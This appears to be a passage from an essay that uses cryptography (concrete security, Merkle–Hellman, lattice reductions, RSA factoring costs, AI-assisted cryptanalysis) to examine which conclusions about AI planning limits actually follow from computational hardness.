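The essay also defines "short-term" broadly. Even settling the Navier–Stokes problem counts as a short-term goal, because others can check the proof. Barak and Edelman place hacking and technological research among the jobs in which AI would have the greatest advantage. So even if they are right about strategy, stronger agents could have very large advantages in most of science and engineering.

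### Checking what one could not find

Barak and Edelman discuss computational hardness only briefly in their essay, and in their argument it helps the weaker side. They point out that checking an answer is generally easier than finding it, so a powerful system could explain its reasoning to a much simpler one. People could then use its results without being able to discover them. In an extreme example, Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, and mathematicians confirmed it with proof checkers before anyone had a readable version.

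Strategies are harder to check than proofs. Barak and Edelman note that the only explanation for a brilliant chess sacrifice may be an exponentially large tree of moves and replies, and they doubt that a board of directors would trust an AI executive whose plans had no shorter justification. This is the difference between NP, where a yes-answer has a short certificate, and PSPACE, where it may not have one.

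Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a fast checker can verify any claim in PSPACE by asking a much more powerful machine a series of random questions. If the claim is false, the checker will almost certainly find a contradiction, whatever answers the machine gives. In principle, a weak player could use this method to confirm who wins from a given Hex position on a huge board without searching the tree of moves. But the method requires exact rules to construct the questions. A company's directors have no such rules for how customers, rivals and courts will behave over the next ten years, so they can't check a business strategy this way.

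## What a sound argument from hardness needs

Cryptographers depend on arguments from hardness to claim that an attacker, however clever, will fail at one particular task, such as reading a message without the key. Banks and armies rely on this claim. To make it precise enough to rely on, cryptographers had to supply the premises that the argument about intelligence leaves out.

The AES cipher, in which sender and receiver share a secret key, is a simple example. In its smallest version, a device picks a 128-bit key at random, so all 2^128 possible keys are equally likely. An attacker who tries 2^80 of them has a 2^(−48) chance of finding the right one, or about one in 280 trillion. The security claim is that no other method does much better.

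Theorists call a claim of this form concrete security. The claim is that, for keys of a fixed length drawn from a known distribution, no attacker who performs at most t operations succeeds with probability above ε. It must also specify what the attacker can do and what counts as success. Some attackers see only encrypted messages, while others can get a device to encrypt messages of their choice. Success may mean finding the key or just telling two encrypted messages apart.

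The claim is about typical inputs because it specifies a distribution, and about a particular size because it specifies the key length. Because of t and ε, it also covers attackers who succeed only occasionally. The definition of the attack determines which real events it covers.

### A cipher built on an NP-complete problem

In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman introduced the idea in 1976 and hoped that NP-completeness might provide a foundation for it. But the attacker's worst case is the defender's best case, as *NP-hard problems aren't always hard* points out. A cipher could be NP-hard to break in the worst case and still be easy to break for all but one key in a billion.

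In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption system based on Subset Sum, the NP-complete problem of making a target total from given numbers. The private key is a list in which each number is larger than the sum of all the earlier ones, such as 2, 3, 7, 14 and 30. Subset Sum is easy for such a list. A total of 23 can't include 30, and it must include 14 because the smaller numbers add up to only 12. That leaves 9, which is the sum of 7 and 2.

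The owner disguises the list by multiplying each number by 17 and keeping the remainder after division by 61. The results, 34, 51, 58, 55 and 22, are the public key. To send the bits 10110, someone adds the first, third and fourth numbers and sends the total, 147. An eavesdropper sees a Subset Sum problem with no obvious pattern. The owner multiplies 147 by 18, which undoes the multiplication by 17, and takes the remainder after division by 61. The result is 23, which the owner can decode immediately using the private list.

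In 1982 Adi Shamir found a polynomial-time method that breaks almost every key of the basic system. It uses fractions that the disguise makes nearly equal. In the example, 34 × 18 is 10 × 61 + 2, so 10/34 is very close to 18/61. So is 15/51, because 51 × 18 is 15 × 61 + 3. Shamir showed how to find such near-matches from the public numbers alone and use them to get a multiplier and a divisor that turn the public key back into an easy list, though not necessarily the owner's.

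Subset Sum is still NP-complete, but the public keys were all disguised versions of easy lists, and its NP-completeness does not imply that such lists are hard. In 1995 the theorist Christos Papadimitriou described it as common knowledge that NP-completeness is "largely irrelevant to public-key cryptography".

The problems that replaced Subset Sum are probably not NP-hard. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The yes-or-no version of factoring is to decide whether a number has a factor between 1 and some limit, and the number's full list of prime factors is a short proof of either answer. If this problem were NP-hard, every unsatisfiable formula would have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable, which most theorists doubt.

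### Making typical keys as hard as the worst ones

For some problems, cryptographers can prove that typical inputs are as hard as the worst ones. The simplest case is the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find the exponent when given a base, a prime, and the remainder left after dividing the power by the prime. For example, 5³ is 125, which leaves remainder 10 when divided by 23, so the discrete logarithm of 10 to base 5 is 3. Computing the remainder from the exponent is easy even for huge numbers. But for well-chosen primes with hundreds of digits, no published method finds the exponent efficiently on an ordinary computer.

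Suppose a program can find only 1% of the exponents for some prime, and the one we want is not among them. We can turn our problem into a random one. To find the logarithm of 10, we pick a random number, such as 6, and multiply 10 by 5⁶. Since 5⁶ leaves remainder 8, the product is 80, which leaves 11. If the program finds that the logarithm of 11 is 9, we subtract 6 to get 3, the logarithm of 10. If it fails, we pick another random number. We can check every answer by computing the power. Each new problem is equally likely to be any of the possible ones, so this takes about a hundred attempts on average.

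Theorists call this random self-reducibility. If even one exponent is hard to find for a given prime, then nearly all of them are, so the worst case does describe the typical case. The result doesn't carry over from one prime to another, though, and for some primes exponents are easy to find. It also leaves open whether any exponent is hard to find.

Miklós Ajtai proved a more ambitious result in 1996. A lattice is a regular grid of points in n dimensions, and the shortest vector problem is to find the grid point closest to the origin, other than the origin itself. This is easy in two dimensions, but the best known methods become extremely slow as n grows. Ajtai connected the hardest lattices to a random puzzle. The puzzle starts with a long list of random vectors whose entries are remainders after division by some number q. The goal is to add and subtract a few of these vectors so that every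 entry of the total is a multiple of q.

The proof shows how a program that solves the random puzzle could find short vectors in any lattice. One starts with long vectors that describe the lattice, then picks points with enough random noise that their positions relative to the lattice look uniform, whatever the lattice is. Rounding those positions gives a random puzzle. The program's solution combines the small noise terms into a lattice vector shorter than the starting ones. Repeating this gives shorter and shorter vectors, until they are within some polynomial factor of the shortest possible.

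The textbook chapter *Lattice Problems* calls the guarantee from Ajtai's theorem much stronger than RSA's, because the theorem requires only that lattice problems are hard for some lattices, while users of RSA assume that random products of primes are hard to factor.

However, the reduction weakens the guarantee. Chris Peikert, a lattice cryptographer, explains in Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026) that such reductions usually increase the dimension, perhaps from n to 10n. With a tenfold increase, a program that breaks random puzzles in dimension 1,000 would give a method for the worst lattices only in dimension 100, which computers may be able to solve without it. The theorem is therefore good evidence that the design has no basic flaw, but it doesn't determine a safe key length.

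P ≠ NP also doesn't imply that the lattice problems are hard. Cryptographers need it to be hard to find vectors within a factor of about n, n^1.5 or n² of the shortest. For a closely related problem, finding the lattice point nearest to a given target, people using AI models proved in August 2026 that approximation is NP-hard for factors up to almost √n. Peikert says NP-hardness is very unlikely for factors of √n or more, for much the same reason as with factoring. The best efficient algorithms achieve only factors that grow almost as fast as 2^n. The problems used in cryptography lie between √n and the factors these algorithms achieve, and their hardness is a conjecture.

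### What the evidence for a conjecture is worth

Cryptographers have no theorem like Stockmeyer and Meyer's circuit bound for a fixed key length. Proving that P differs from NP would not be enough to show that their systems are secure, because if we live in Heuristica or Pessiland, P differs from NP but public-key cryptography is impossible. Cryptographers therefore publish their systems, invite attacks and record how much computation the best attacks need.

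For RSA, the record includes costs at particular sizes. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, describes how Stephen Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to adapt factoring software for graphics processors. In September 2026 the software factored an 896-bit challenge number in ten days, using about 30 processor-years. The best published method for large numbers, the number field sieve, takes roughly

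exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps for a number N, if one ignores smaller terms. By this formula, a 1,024-bit number should cost about 30 times as much as the 896-bit one, and a 2,048-bit number about 35 billion times as much, or roughly 10^12 processor-years. This is the kind of figure that the argument about intelligence would need for planning or strategy. But it is an estimate of what one method costs, and a better method would lower it.

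*Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agents, working with cryptographers, found better methods that reduce the resources needed to factor 1,024-bit RSA keys and to forge signatures with them. Keys that short were already obsolete, and keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

A month later, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In the statement, the companies describe the weaknesses as mathematical and say they have always existed, but don't name the algorithms or describe the methods. According to the companies, the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography,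 which is meant to resist quantum computers. Both companies are nevertheless moving their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

The statement also gives the usual reason for trusting a cipher, that systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". That trust depends on who has made the attempts. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) recounts that HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in it after about 60 hours of mostly independent work. For the smallest test version, the number of operations needed to recover a secret key fell from about 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. HAWK's designers withdrew it. No production system was affected, according to Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses*.

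Conjectured hardness is difficult to use as a limit on superhuman agents because the evidence for it is that people, with their methods and computers, have failed to find efficient attacks. That failure supports predictions about attackers of similar ability. Extending them to much stronger attackers is an extrapolation, and HAWK shows how badly wrong such an extrapolation can be.

Failures by strong attackers are better evidence. In November 2026 Anthropic released results about lattices and reported that it had found no better attack on lattices without special structure. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes this as meaningful support for systems based on such lattices. It also asks AI companies to report which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each attempt, since a failure is hard to interpret without that information.

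The most prominent of the November results was a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices, whose repeating patterns allow shorter keys. Two of the US post-quantum standards rely on such lattices. Before the paper came out, Aaronson wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that the underlying problems could no longer count as hard for quantum computers, though he expected the algorithm to be impractical. After it appeared, he wrote in an update that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether someone could improve one part of the running time (quoted in Tsai, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, 2026).

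A structured lattice of this kind consists of k blocks of size n. For fixed k, the algorithm takes n^(O(log n)) steps, barely more than polynomial time, but the exponent also grows with k. The standards keep n at 256 and increase k to get more security. With n = 256, n^(log₂ n) is only 2^64, but multiplying the exponent by 16 makes it 2^1024. CIRG estimates that breaking the smallest version of either standard with this algorithm would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, so older attacks need far fewer operations. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, advises people who use the standards to do nothing for now.

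An asymptotic result, whether an attack or a hardness theorem, doesn't establish whether a fixed key length is safe. Cryptographers take the new algorithm seriously because someone may improve it, and CIRG expects that to happen soon. It isn't yet known whether any improvement will reduce the computation needed to break keys of the lengths now in use.

### Vardi and Fortnow on reporting assumptions

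In February 2016, two computer scientists disagreed about how prominently people should mention a conjecture when they report a conclusion that depends on it. Moshe Vardi, the editor of the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, had published a letter called "The Moral Hazard of Complexity-Theoretic Assumptions", and Fortnow replied in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016).

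One of Vardi's examples was edit distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turn one string into another (three for "kitten" and "sitting"). A standard method takes about n² steps for strings of length n. In 2015, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk proved that a method with a smaller exponent would refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). According to Fortnow, Vardi mainly complained that the press had oversold such results, for instance by reporting that nobody could ever improve on the standard method.

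Fortnow thought that Vardi accepted the technical position. Theorists can't yet prove strong lower bounds without assumptions, so they rely on conjectures such as SETH and the unique games conjecture. Fortnow granted that nobody could be completely confident in these conjectures, but he didn't expect anyone to disprove them soon, so he thought they pointed to extreme hardness. He also preferred slightly inaccurate press coverage to none. A commenter replied that inaccurate coverage might lead to a "Theory Winter", like the periods when disappointment led to deep cuts in AI funding.

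In October 2026 the unique games conjecture and the limit on approximating Vertex Cover that Fortnow had mentioned became theorems, but SETH was refuted. The limit on edit distance still has some support, because Backurs and Indyk's proof also works from the variant of SETH with clauses of any length, which remains open. Fortnow was right that the conjectures would last for a while. But a reader who had learned only that improvement was impossible would not have known that the refutation of SETH affected this claim, or that the claim now rests on a different assumption.

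Vardi's caution matters even more for claims about intelligence, which people tend to repeat without the technical conditions. Stating the assumptions behind "No machine will ever plan much better than we do" turns what sounds like a fact about machines into a claim that someone can test.

### When the mathematics holds and the system fails

A cipher can also fail while the problem behind it remains hard. In 2006 a programmer working on Debian, a version of Linux, removed code that seemed to be causing warnings. For almost two years, the random numbers used to make new keys depended on little more than a process number with about 33,000 possible values. An attacker could generate every possible key of a given type in advance. Factoring was no easier than before, but the keys no longer came from the distribution that the security claim depended on.

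The definition of the attack can also be too narrow. In 1996 Paul Kocher showed that an attacker can sometimes work out a private key by measuring how long a device takes to use it. A proof that considers only the messages doesn't cover this attack.

Such failures are common even in published designs. Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026), in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis*, had AI agents propose and test attacks, then reviewed the results themselves. They report that eight published constructions fail at settings their designers had stated or don't meet claims their designers had made. In one voting system, voters under pressure could no longer hide how they had voted. A scheme meant to commit its user to one message could be opened to reveal any message. Every failure was "one level above the assumption it rests on", so the underlying problems may be as hard as believed.

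One cause they identify is an encoding that doesn't mark where each item ends. For example, the pairs ("ab", "c") and ("a", "bc") both become "abc". If a system signs only the encoded string, a signature on the first pair is also valid for the second, however hard the signature scheme is to break.

Someone who uses hardness to argue that an AI system can't do something faces the same problem on a larger scale. Cryptographers can at least write down what their system does and what inputs each party may send it, but nobody has a comparable description of a market or a war.

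### Which conclusions follow

The table separates conclusions that follow if P ≠ NP from those that need something more. "Efficient" means that a method runs in polynomial time.

| Conclusion | Follows if P ≠ NP? | Extra premise needed |
|---|---|---|
| No efficient method is right about every 3-SAT formula | Yes | None |
| No efficient planner always finds a shortest plan, even in Blocksworld | Yes | None |
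| No efficient method guarantees a tour within 1,000 times the cheapest, for arbitrary travel costs | Yes | None |
| Nobody can find a workable timetable for this school | No | A minimum cost for timetables of this size and kind |
| This agent can't read our messages | No | A conjecture about random keys of this length, and no way around the cipher |
| This agent can't outplan us | No | Evidence that our plans are already close to the best possible |
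| A far stronger agent would gain little | No | Evidence about how rewards depend on the quality of solutions |
| No machine can learn to behave like a person | No | Proof that human behaviour includes cases no fast method can learn |

The timetable shows how much work it can take to state and support an extra premise. Suppose a school has 1,000 pupils and 40 lesson slots a week, and its pupils' subject choices vary as they have over the past ten years. One premise of a sound argument might be that no program, even with a year of computing, can find a clash-free timetable for more than 1% of such years. The argument would also need the premise that the school can't hire another teacher or teach on Saturdays. To support the first premise, one could run the best solvers on many sets of choices and see whether they fail.

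Even if the solvers did fail, the evidence of hardness would be weaker than it is for a good cipher. Thousands of specialists try to break the important ciphers, often for money or fame, but nobody works that hard on a school's timetable. Cryptographers can also switch to longer keys when an attack needs less computation than before, whereas the school can't make its timetable harder in order to preserve an argument about intelligence.

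We can sometimes prove that no agent could plan much better than we do, but we prove it by solving a hard problem, or nearly solving it, rather than by showing that the problem is hard. No superintelligence will find a shorter tour of the South Korean bars than Helsgaun's, and none can shorten the best known world tour by more than about 0.05%. When a problem is so hard that we can neither solve it nor closely bound its best solution, we don't know how far our plans are from the best, and a stronger agent may be able to improve on them a lot.
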